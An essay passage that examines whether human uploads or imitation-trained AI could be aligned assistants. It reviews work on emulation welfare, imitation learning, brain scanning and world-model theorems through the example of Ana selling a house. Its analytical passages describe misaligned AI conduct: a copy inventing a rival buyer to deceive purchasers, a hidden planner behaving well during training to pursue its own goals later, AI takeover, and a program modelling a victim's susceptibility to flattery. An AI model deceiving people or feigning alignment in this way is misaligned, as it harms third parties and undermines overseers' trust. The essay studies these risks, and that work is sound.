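Bad treatment could turn a copy against Ana even if its values never changed. Wyeth accepts that someone could probably torture almost any emulation into acting against its original, though he thinks this could be a very small share of the possible outcomes. Ana would give up her own bank details under torture, so this isn't really a fault in the copying. But a copy on a server is easier to hurt in secret than she is. Another commenter worried that people would run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them, while governments had little reason to step in. Wyeth replied, perhaps rightly, that people would put a great deal of work into a plan once uploading looked practical, but he didn't say what the plan would be.

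Isolation could do similar damage without any malice. Wyeth gives the example of an upload run 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. At that speed, a friend's one-second "good morning" would take almost three hours to hear, and a week would feel like about 190 years. He says basically competent schemes would avoid this, and they probably could, by running the upload more slowly or giving it company at its own speed. Either remedy would make it less useful as a cheap, fast assistant.

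### Loyal to Ana, dangerous to others

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment and ethics, argues in *3. Uploading* that uploads aren't aligned with other people, or with each other, because humans aren't either. As evidence, he cites Stalin and the existence of locks. By his standard, an aligned agent has no selfish desires and wants to survive only so that it can keep helping, which even extremely good parents don't meet. He fears a race in which whoever upgrades fastest rules everyone else, and concludes that people need aligned AI to keep uploads in check.

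Suppose Ana's copy gets the family to raise their offer by inventing a third buyer. If Ana would have done the same, the copy has served her faithfully, even though it cheated the family. An emulation of a tyrant could be perfectly aligned with the tyrant. Dearnaley's argument is therefore a reason not to give uploads great power, but it doesn't settle whether they would serve their originals. Wyeth responded to a similar worry by proposing to upload many people, so that the decent ones could band together against the rest. This might work if the uploads stay roughly equal in power, which Dearnaley doubts.

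Both complaints have the same cause: self-interest makes an upload dangerous to strangers, and it also makes Ana's copy want the house for itself.

### What Ana might owe the copy

Ana might also wrong her copy. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma begins as an incoherent average of their minds, and her makers train her for millions of subjective years to be sane, useful and safe. They trick her into thinking she has escaped, and erase her memory when she misbehaves. For many office tasks, they make her believe she has just returned from a nice holiday, because she works best that way.

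Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in this treatment: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They argue that anyone who tries to align such a being ethically must address all ten, but they don't claim that doing so is impossible.

A flawless copy of Ana would avoid some of these problems, because it would wake up sane, with values nobody had trained into it. But many ways of making it reliable would bring them back. Restarting it from Monday's scan destroys whoever it has become since. Someone would have to stage a false opportunity to find out whether it would take the house for itself. Editing its values so that it scores outcomes by Ana's column looks a lot like brainwashing.

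Ana could argue that the copy agreed to all this, since it remembers signing the clinic's form. Consent is a harder problem for Emma, because nobody could ask her before the process that made her able to consent, and she has to be deceived for the tests to work. Ana agreed as an ordinary adult who knew what she was signing. But Bradley and Saad also point out that consent at one time doesn't guarantee consent later, when a mind has changed. The copy would have an obvious reason to withdraw its consent once it found out that it was the one in the computer.

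Giving a copy a pleasant simulated life wouldn't make up for wronging it either. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify stealing $1,000 from her. Being kind to Friday's copy also does nothing for the copy that the clinic deleted on Thursday.

The copy might feel nothing. Kent notes that consciousness might depend on what a mind is made of as well as how it is organised. Bradley and Saad reply that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would be enough to require a justification, because she might have an enormous amount of experience. That reasoning is weaker for a copy that runs for an hour, but few people would accept a 1% chance of killing someone in order to get help selling a house.

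Schwitzgebel's own objection applies even to a copy that is delighted to serve. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He argues that an AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression. A safe and aligned AI can't do that, so he concludes that nobody should make one with such standing. A self-respecting soldier might throw himself on a grenade to save a child's life, but he shouldn't die to save the child's left hand. Full alignment could require an AI to sacrifice itself in both cases. He allows an exception if all of humanity is at risk and only such an AI could save it, and he accepts that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering,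 will probably disagree.

This is a problem for strong sufficiency. An ordinary copy of Ana would have her self-respect, so it would stand up for itself and might keep the house. A copy that always put her first would be reliable, but it would be the kind of servant that Schwitzgebel thinks nobody should create. The best reply concerns people whose copies would be devoted without editing. Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere that an AI person should have a long time to explore its values before committing to serve anyone. A copy would remember doing this throughout childhood, so its devotion could be more its own than that of a machine built to obey, though it would still need to be free to stop serving.

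Pruss (2026) would forbid making a copy even if nobody asked it to serve. He argues that making a digital person for any purpose of one's own treats it as a mere means, even if that purpose is for it to live freely. This seems too strict, since parents also have children for reasons of their own. His more serious objection is that the designer of a digital person chooses its basic purposes in life, but a faithful copy of Ana would get its purposes from her life.

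Copying a person also raises the question of how many people's rights are at stake. Dearnaley would give an original and all her copies one vote and one set of human rights to share. That would stop Ana from multiplying her votes, but she and the copy could then fight over how to use the vote and rights they share. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, notes that systems of individual rights assume stable, countable persons, an assumption that fails for beings that can divide and merge at will.

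### A sufferer inside the assistant

An AI might create such a being without anyone asking for a copy. Suppose Ana's ordinary assistant tries to predict how she would feel if she came home to a bulldozer in the garden. If it does this by running a sufficiently detailed model of her, the model might actually suffer that shock, and suffer it again for each version of the sale the assistant considers. Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have both raised this worry. In the preprint of their paper, Bradley and Saad cite Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one of the few exceptions in a literature that largely ignores AI systems that people might owe moral consideration.

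Nobody knows how much detail a model would need before it could suffer, though a few thousand preference weights almost certainly wouldn't be enough. Dearnaley would treat a program as person-like if it had learned to simulate someone accurately from data about her, even without a brain scan, and even if it were a conventional language model with none of the inner structure of a brain. Others would say that such a program only imitates distress. An assistant could reduce the risk of creating a model that suffers by reasoning about Ana without simulating her, as her friends do, or by waiting to ask her. But if Wyeth is right that alignment requires an emulation, every agent smarter than Ana and aligned with her would carry this risk.

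## Could an AI learn a person gradually until it reproduces them?

The copy of Ana in the last section came from an imaginary clinic. Engineers could try to make a real copy by scanning her brain or by training a program on what she does. A scan would have to capture enough of the mechanism behind her decisions to run on a computer, while training would have to infer that mechanism from her decisions.

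*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could write convincingly in the diarist's style. If a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds far less information than it would take to reconstruct the writer's brain.

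Their standard is stricter than Ana needs, since she only wants the program to answer as she would. But sharing Ana's internal workings would be a good reason to expect a program to give her answers in new situations, and we need some other reason to expect this of a program that has only learned from her behaviour.

### Habits and reasons

Imitation learning proceeds by small corrections. Developers collect records of the situations Ana was in and what she did in each. For every record, the program gives a probability to each thing she might have done, and the training software computes a loss:

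loss = −ln P(what Ana did | her situation)

If Ana hung up on a caller and the program had given that an 80% chance, the loss is about 0.22. If it had given 5%, the loss is about 3. The software then nudges the program's weights in whatever direction would have made the loss smaller, and moves on to the next record. (Weights here are the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network, not the preference weights in Ana's scoring rule.)

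The loss depends on what Ana did, not on why. Suppose the records contain six calls that she cut short, all from rude salesmen and all at dinnertime. "Ana hangs up during dinner" and "Ana won't deal with rude people" fit these records equally well. But if the developer's agent rings at eleven in the morning and is rude to her, only the second implies that she will hang up.

More varied records would help. One rude call at noon would count against the dinner rule, and over thousands of such cases, a short account of Ana's reasons might predict her behaviour better than a long list of habits. So an AI can learn something like a person's reasoning by imitating them, but only where their past behaviour distinguishes that reasoning from the alternatives.

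### The alien actress

The plan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* depends on the hope that a program trained to predict Ana will end up simulating her and then apply that simulated mind to new problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this. He compares the program to an alien actress who must predict what a person will do, and argues that she has to be smarter than the person she plays.

Predicting a person can take more computation than simulating them. Imagine a perfect simulation of Ana that includes some randomness, as a brain might. One run produces one thing Ana might do. Training, however, requires the probability that the simulation would do what Ana actually did, and estimating that takes many runs. To estimate the chance that she phones her brother tonight, you could run the simulation 1,000 times and count the calls. Counting is impractical for a 20-word email. If Ana has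 ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible emails, and almost no run will produce the one she sent. Predicting one word at a time is still hard. To predict the twentieth word, for example, the program has to infer from the first 19 what Ana was thinking when she chose it.

Training might therefore favour a system that is smarter than Ana and predicts her by reasoning about her rather than thinking as she does. Wyeth considers this argument sound but doesn't know whether such a system would develop long-term goals beyond prediction. Even without such goals, it might imitate Ana perfectly in familiar situations but badly in situations it hadn't encountered in training.

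The argument applies most clearly to near-perfect prediction, since a mediocre predictor of Ana needn't be smarter than she is. The possibility that the AI is like an actress playing Ana becomes a worry as the imitation gets very good, which is also when people would be most tempted to rely on it.

### Training on brain data

Wyeth proposes to fix this by making prediction easier. If Ana's next action followed with certainty from information the program had, one run of a simulation would predict it, and an actress would have no advantage. He would therefore give the program detailed recordings from Ana's brain and body, along with information about her circumstances.

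But the program could then learn to read Ana's decision from the recordings without learning how she reached it, because her brain settles on her words shortly before she speaks. To counter this, Wyeth would gradually increase the gap between each recording and the action the program has to predict. At first the program might see Ana's brain as it was a fraction of a second before she acted, later a minute before, and eventually a day before (he doesn't give a schedule). To predict her from an old recording, the program has to work out for itself how her thinking continued.

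He also wants developers to train the program from scratch rather than adapt a large existing model. A program trained this way would probably not start out much smarter than Ana, even if the precautions failed.

Gwern Branwen's *‘brain imitation learning’ directory* lists earlier work on training with bodily signals, including using human brain activity to guide machine learning and adding eye movements to imitation learning in Atari games. In Wyeth's version, fresh recordings make cheating easy, but stale ones bring back the uncertainty that favoured the actress. It is an open question whether some schedule avoids both problems. The program would also need far more data about Ana, because it starts from scratch, without what a language model has learned about people in general.

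Nobody can collect that data today either. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, scanners that work from outside the skull can't pick out individual neurons. Researchers make finer recordings in people only in clinical settings and only from tiny regions.

### Would an imitator be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it, so an AI that seized control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation.

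Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one, Yudkowsky argues that a program that imitates people making plans must contain something that can plan, and that a good planner will find it useful to take over. They reply that a planning routine only outputs a plan. If the program works out how Ana would get the roof mended, it produces a list of phone calls, and nobody has shown that any part of the program would make phone calls of its own. People also plan rather lazily, so an accurate imitation of Ana would too.

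In another argument, a hidden planner imitates people well throughout training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter point out that during training this planner's only useful job would be to approve the output of whichever part of the network does the imitating. Something much simpler could do that job, so training should tend to replace the planner. They admit that this reply is not conclusive.

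I would trust these replies more in familiar situations than in strange ones. Nobody has ever been able to control everyone, so there are no records of what people do with that power, and an imitator would have to extrapolate in the case that matters most. Avoiding extinction is also a minimal standard, which a program could easily meet and still sell Ana's house to the wrong buyer.

Cohen and Hutter were themselves more pessimistic in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025), a paper written with colleagues about using an imitator to restrain another AI. The paper covers agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent so that it earns more reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for departing from what an imitator predicts a trusted person would do.

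Suppose Ana's AI is selling her house. It is rewarded for a high price and penalized for departing from the predictions of an imitator, a model of what Ana would do. Ana has never sold a house, so the imitator is uncertain how she would go about it and assigns a 1 in 200 chance to her inventing a rival buyer. The penalty for inventing one with certainty is ln 200, or about 5.3, and a large enough reward outweighs it. If the real Ana would never do this, a penalty based on her true probabilities would be infinite, so the reward can outweigh the penalty only because the imitator is uncertain about her.

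The paper's alternative is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This builds on work such as *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which gave the first formal results for an imitator in a world that doesn't reset after mistakes, such as a bad house sale. The guarantees are attractive, but the ideal version needs far too much computation to run, and the imitator can't get help from Ana while she is out of reach.

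Wyeth claims only that some safe method of imitation should exist, not that imitation with large neural networks is safe by default. Wei Dai was sceptical because machine learning is notoriously bad at handling unfamiliar situations. Wyeth replied that this ability is improving quickly in practice and that theorists increasingly understand it. He also argued that AI that never learns to cope with the unfamiliar is much less dangerous anyway.

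Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, disputed that last point in the same discussion, arguing that imitation might fail where other methods succeed. If no human had ever played the board game Go, there would be nobody to imitate, but DeepMind's AlphaZero could still have mastered the game by playing against itself.

### A person who keeps learning

Ana also changes as she learns. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation can't capture this ability in people.

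Byrnes imagines training a network on a record of another AI learning the Atari game Breakout. The learner plays very badly at first and improves over a million rounds by changing its own weights. After the network is trained, its developers freeze its weights. Byrnes expects it to be able to copy the play in the record, but he doesn't expect it to keep improving as the learner would. To do that, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the learner's weights using only its own fixed weights and temporary internal activity.

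An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could learn to reproduce a person, because it would consider every possible program, including that of the learner it is imitating, and converge on the right one. A real network can only converge on whichever of its own possible settings comes closest. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning process will produce after millions of steps is to run it, and that developers who do so are no longer doing imitation learning.

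On his view, a language model might imitate Ana as she is now, or as she would be after a month of studying law, but not the learning that changes her during that month. At least, it couldn't imitate that learning in a way that would extend to years spent building up a new field of knowledge. Notes wouldn't fix this, just as no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a leading expert.

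One commenter argued that a language model can reason for far more steps than a single pass through the network allows, because it can write notes and read them back. Byrnes answered with an experiment that nobody had run, in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then give it a linear algebra textbook. He predicted that the model couldn't build on the subject, because each idea depends on earlier ones and the model would have to make sense of the whole book again, with the same weights, every time it produced a word. Its own notes would only add to the text it had to make sense of. The commenter replied that further training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, and that the intermediate results it stores while reading can work much like updated weights.

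Another commenter thought that the limit Byrnes had found applied to transformers, the usual design for language models, and not to imitation itself. A network that carries a large memory from step to step could in principle store another learner's weights and update them. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle but doubted that training would ever find such a solution. A third commenter built a toy example in which a network with this kind of memory imitated a standard rule for choosing between slot machines. The network was trained on runs of 50 steps but kept learning successfully up to step 100. This is a counterexample to any blanket claim that imitation can't reproduce learning, but the rule only has to keep a few running totals, and a person's learning involves much more.

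Byrnes also proposed a good test for larger systems. Researchers could end the training record before the teacher has finished improving, then see whether the student goes on to outperform everything in the record. A commenter thought a published experiment had already shown a student doing this, but later conceded that he had misread a graph. Impressive results from leading AI models don't answer the question, because their developers use reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

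Adding a separate method of continual learning to an imitator weakens the case that it is safe. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If its developers then let it keep improving by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only systems that do nothing but imitate, so it no longer applies to this program.

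Developers will still be tempted to add something to pure imitation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people it imitates. Wyeth's emulation could still think faster than Ana, but he expects it to need much more computing power than the usual methods to get the same results.

Wyeth replied to Byrnes that he wants an agent trained only by imitation, with better algorithms that imitate faithfully for longer. Since people learn, a good enough imitation of a person would also learn, and in the same way. Byrnes thinks building such an imitation would amount to reverse-engineering the human brain.

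Byrnes is persuasive about today's networks but less so about every possible imitator. How much this matters depends on what Ana wants from her copy. If it only has to keep up with her, developers can retrain it every week on her latest behaviour, and Ana does the learning herself. The task is harder if the copy has to change before she does, for instance by living through a quiet month in the house and forming a wish that she hasn't formed yet. Such a change may be easier to imitate than the invention of a new science, since many people have written about losing a parent. But this is also where an emulation was supposed to do better than a simpler model.

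### Extracting Ana from a world model

A commenter on Wyeth's proposal suggested that developers train an AI to predict the world, including people, and then find the part of its world model that represents Ana, rather than training a program to imitate her.

The AI could then draw on everything it knew about physics, psychology and neuroscience, and its model of Ana would improve as its general knowledge did. It could keep track of her present state of mind more easily than an imitator that no longer had contact with her. It could also answer questions about things she hasn't seen. For example, if the AI had inferred that the roof beams were rotten, it could work out what she would want if she knew.

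Finding Ana inside the model would be hard because an AI might represent her in terms that match no human concept. Researchers call the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*. The commenter thought this approach would be harder than imitation and would also need new methods of continual learning, but expected stronger guarantees from it. Wyeth agreed that it would be harder and compared it to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the assistance game discussed earlier. He thought something similar might be necessary once an imitator had to interact with the original to work out how to behave in new situations.

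Developers also can't extract more than the AI has learned. If the AI has learned only a rough model of Ana because that predicts her well enough for its task, they can't extract a detailed one.

### How close is brain scanning?

Scanning Ana's brain would avoid having to guess her mind from her behaviour. *Research Report* (2025), the web edition of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, lists the minimum requirements for a brain emulation: it must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, include different types of cell, and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. An emulation that meets these requirements could still be inaccurate.

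A connectome is a complete map of a nervous system's connections. The table shows where things stood in late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Connections mapped | What simulations can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten datasets from different individuals | Reproduce basic behaviour, such as a realistic zigzag crawl |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brains, male and female | Predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
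| Larval zebrafish | Several whole brains imaged, with corrections under way | Reproduce eye control and reactions to moving scenery |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Model patches of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain | Run at nearly human scale with much simplified biology, mainly to test computers |

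The fly simulation is less lifelike than it may sound. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* calls it a huge technical achievement but notes that it used a very simple neuron model and left out the fly's body.

The worm better shows how much a map leaves out. It has only 300 neurons, and researchers published its first connectome in 1986, yet nobody has a faithful emulation of it. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity only about 20 seconds ahead. Another group stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because chemicals also carry messages outside the mapped connections.

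For this reason, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates scanning from "functionalization", which means turning the scan into a working model. Zanichelli and colleagues hope that researchers can learn how structure determines function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. But no one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution, even in the worm.

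A human brain is also about 1.4 million times the size of the mapped sample, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells. Images of a whole brain would fill at least two trillion gigabytes before compression. Costs are falling fast, though, partly because AI now does much of the tracing. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030 and budgets $100 billion for a human connectome. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Better AI tools could shorten that, but cheaper tracing wouldn't by itself solve functionalization.

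Current methods of mapping a brain in this much detail also work only after death, which would matter to Ana more than the price. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals and cut it into slices thinner than a thousandth of a millimetre. A copy made this way might one day help settle her estate after she died, but it couldn't sell her mother's house for her while she was away hiking.

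## Does theory show that a capable assistant must contain a model of the person?

Nobody can copy Ana on purpose yet, but Wyeth expects that an AI that served her well enough would end up containing a copy of her. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he says he would like a theorem showing that an aligned agent must contain a model of its principal. His template is the "good regulator theorem" from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. The closest existing results don't prove as much as he wants, though some prove a surprising amount.

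### Regulators and doorstops

A regulator keeps something within bounds, as a thermostat does with temperature. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", most of Wyeth's theorem would follow, because an AI that keeps Ana's affairs in order is a regulator and Ana is a large part of what it regulates.

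Conant and Ashby's proof supports a much weaker claim than their title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the proof relies on several strong assumptions. They explain that it shows only that a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby counted this policy as a model, but a deterministic policy can ignore the state completely. If an assistant could keep Ana's affairs under control by answering every email with "Ana is away", that policy would count as a model of her affairs. The proof also excludes regulators that are more complicated than necessary.

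Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, using a different idea of a model. They describe an agent by its internal states, what it does in each state, and how its sensor readings move it from one state to another. An observer decides which situations count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good situations that it and its environment never leave once in it.

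The observer can then treat each internal state as a belief. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 18 and 21 degrees, and in normal operation its heating is on only when the room is between 18 and 20. The observer can interpret "heating on" as the belief that the room is between 18 and 20 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently, so the agent never rules out a possibility compatible with both its earlier beliefs and its latest reading.

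This shows that people can *interpret* every good regulator as having a model, but the model may be trivial. The paper's example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. At the other extreme, each clue changes what a detective believes and does next.

If only an AI can sell Ana's house, and it never signs anything, the house will stay unsold for as long as the AI runs. The AI doesn't need to know anything about Ana to do this. If all she wanted was not to lose the house, it would be a good assistant. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on how much an assistant must know about the person it serves.

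### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must have learned if it is good at achieving many different goals.

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, P is the probability that the next state is *s′*. The agent can see which state it is in, it has at least two actions, the probabilities never change, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a table of estimates of P, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

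A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as collecting the deeds and then taking them to the notary, or a set of alternative sequences, any one of which is enough. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent counts as general if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The failure rate δ is 0 for a perfect agent, and any agent meets the requirement when δ = 1. The theorem also assumes that the agent never acts at random, but it assumes nothing about how developers built or trained it.

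The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose Ana is home again and the AI asks her to sign a form every Sunday. We want to find out what the AI has learned about her chance of signing. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- send her a blue note first, after which she must sign at most 10 of the next 50 forms
- send her a red note first, after which she must sign more than 10 of them

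The AI must commit with its first note, so the note's colour shows which result it treats as more likely. We then repeat the question with 11 in place of 10, then 12, and so on. If Ana signs 30% of the time, a perfect agent switches from red to blue at 15, so we can recover her rate as 15/50. Ana never has to see the 50 forms, because we need only the AI's first move.

Doing this for every state, action and result recovers the whole table. A less than perfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimates can be off. Richens and colleagues prove that

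error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where the error is the gap between the estimate and the true probability P. Each trial in the bet takes two sub-goals and the opening move takes one, so 50 trials correspond to a depth of 101.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | about 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | about 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | about 0.07 |
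| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | about 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 19,801 | 0 | about 0.001 |

The third row shows that even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have learned accurate probabilities, provided it achieves that rate on long enough goals. For nearly perfect agents, the true error shrinks faster than the bound as goals get longer.

In the fourth row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself. An event with a 1% chance of happening in each trial has about a 60% chance of never happening in 50 trials. A perfect agent will therefore bet that it never happens, just as it would if the event were impossible. The same is true of any event with a chance below about 1.4%. Suppose seeing her mother's signature on a form has a 1% chance of sending Ana to bed for a week. We could not tell from these bets whether the AI knew that, and the theorem does not imply that it had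 learned it. A rare reaction can still matter a great deal, so the harm from leaving things out needs separate treatment.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration and tried to recover each agent's world model from its choices alone. With goals of depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows only that outsiders can recover a model from an agent that has one. The claim that a capable agent must have one still depends on the theorem.

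### One step ahead

The result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues call these agents *myopic* and prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from a perfect myopic agent's choices.

To get Ana's signature today, the AI only has to know that phoning her is more likely to work than writing to her. It should phone whether the chances are 60% and 50% or 6% and 5%. For longer goals, the AI has to weigh one uncertain sequence of events against another, so the sizes of the chances matter.

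This supports the earlier point that an AI running Ana's affairs for years needs a fuller picture of her than an AI choosing between two offers, because it pursues many long goals. Unlike Wyeth's version, this one has a proof, at least for the simple worlds the theorem covers.

### What the AI can't see

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but nobody can see the whole of Ana's state of mind. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption. It also allows agents to act at random, as long as δ is below ½. At ½, an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin between the two sides of every bet, so we could learn nothing from its choices. The paper also shows that, for agents that see everything and don't act at random, competence at goals with just two alternatives is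 enough.

Cifuentes admits that the result for hidden states is odd, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the goals he uses, the agent can do no better after its first move than act at random until the right situations come up, so its only real decision is the bet it makes with that move. It might achieve a goal without ever finding out that it had. He notes that the result could fail if the agent also had to be quick.

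It also depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the hidden probabilities. It is an open question which of them, if any, it would still need to know.

For Ana, this difference matters more than the theorem. If the AI's goal is for her to be at peace with the sale, it must estimate how likely each course of action is to leave her at peace. If its goal is for her to *say* she is satisfied, it only has to predict what she will say, and her private regrets matter only if they affect what she says. The second kind of goal is much easier to train on because developers can observe whether the AI has achieved it.

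### What this implies about Ana

Ana is part of her AI's environment, so a general agent has to predict whatever in her affects its goals. How detailed its model of her must be depends on which outcomes those goals distinguish. If the goals are only about whether forms are signed, the agent needs only a short list of her signing rates. If they covered her friendships, health and moods, it would need a much richer model. If they covered everything she might ever do, the model would approach an emulation in Wyeth's sense, since it would predict her responses in every situation.

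Even then, it might not capture why she responds as she does. Richens and colleagues point out that their agents need not know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. If Ana's low mood and her unopened post always occur together, the AI can succeed without knowing which causes the other. That would matter if someone else started opening her post. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. That result is closer to what Wyeth needs, because an emulation is supposed to stay accurate in new situations.

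The assumption that the agent can always get back to an earlier state is harder to repair. Ana remembers the forms she has already been asked to sign, and by the fortieth Sunday she may be sick of them. If the "state" includes her memory, the AI can't return her to where she started, and if it doesn't, her chance of signing changes from week to week. The AI also can't restore a demolished house. So the proof doesn't strictly apply to irreversible decisions, where a mistake about Ana would harm her most. Richens and colleagues expect that having to learn the world will limit agents even more in realistic environments, which is plausible but unproven.

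The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given and uses them, along with its behaviour, to recover its world model. Inferring what someone wants from their behaviour is a different problem. An AI whose goal is to get the highest price has to predict whether Ana will sign, but it needn't take into account whether she would be glad she did. The theorem applies equally to a fraudster's program. To be able to achieve many long goals involving Ana, the program would need to have learned how she responds to flattery, urgency and official-looking letters.

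A commenter on Wyeth's post raised this problem without the mathematics. He agreed that a powerful program aligned with a person would have an accurate model of that person, but thought the same would be true of any powerful, goal-seeking program that dealt with people. Modelling people is useful for almost any purpose, he argued, so it has no special connection to alignment. Wyeth replied that building a model of a person differs from using it "as a core element of your decision making algorithm", which is what his definition of necessity requires.

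Wyeth is right about the difference, but his reply doesn't go far enough, because a fraudster's decisions also depend heavily on a model of the victim. What matters is whether an AI uses its model of Ana to predict what she will do or to judge which outcomes are better. Suppose it learns that she has decided to keep the house. A faithful AI stops trying to sell, while a fraudulent one tries a different sales pitch. Both change their behaviour because of what they know about her, but only the faithful one changes its goal. Richens and colleagues are clear that their theorem shows only that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not what the agent uses it for.

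### Handing over every decision

Wyeth also mentioned *Margins of Misalignment*, unpublished work by Daniel Herrmann and B. A. Levinstein that Herrmann had presented at the alignment conference ILIAD 2. Wyeth said it contained roughly the right style of theorem, one about choices. The work seems to have appeared in December 2025, with three more authors, as *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. In it, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should let an agent decide for her.

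In the first case, a principal is willing to hand over *every* decision to the agent. An earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues shows that if she and the agent have the same values, she must trust its judgement totally, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must come to expect that too.

Herrmann and colleagues then consider an AI whose values may differ from Ana's. Suppose Ana learns exactly what the AI believes and wants. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that she should hand over every decision only if, whenever she would then prefer one action to another, the AI prefers it too. This is roughly because if they disagreed about even one pair of actions, she could face a choice between exactly those two, and she would do better to make it herself.

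That condition is demanding, but it concerns only how closely two rankings agree, not what the AI contains. A stranger who had never met Ana could satisfy it by happening to rank every action as she would. To conclude that near-perfect agreement requires a detailed model of Ana, Wyeth still needs his premise that her values are about as complex as her mind. The theorem supports a different step in his argument by explaining why an AI with complete authority over her life couldn't safely leave out any part of her values.

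Herrmann and colleagues find that limited delegation requires much less. An agent may know more than the principal, or have options that she lacks, and either advantage can outweigh a difference in values. Suppose an estate agent would keep 2% of the price of Ana's house and doesn't care what happens to it, but knows a family who would pay 450,000 and live there. Ana would receive 441,000 and the house would stay standing, which is better than either offer she has. She should let him sell it, though she would be unwise to let him make more personal decisions for her.

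These results assume that both parties have consistent preferences and maximise expected value. Ana doesn't fit this assumption, because she changes her mind whenever she sees the roofer's bill. Herrmann and colleagues argue that real cases can only be harder. That seems right for handing over everything, but her inconsistency also means that she may have no complete preference ranking for an AI to match.

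### What a theorem about principals would have to prove

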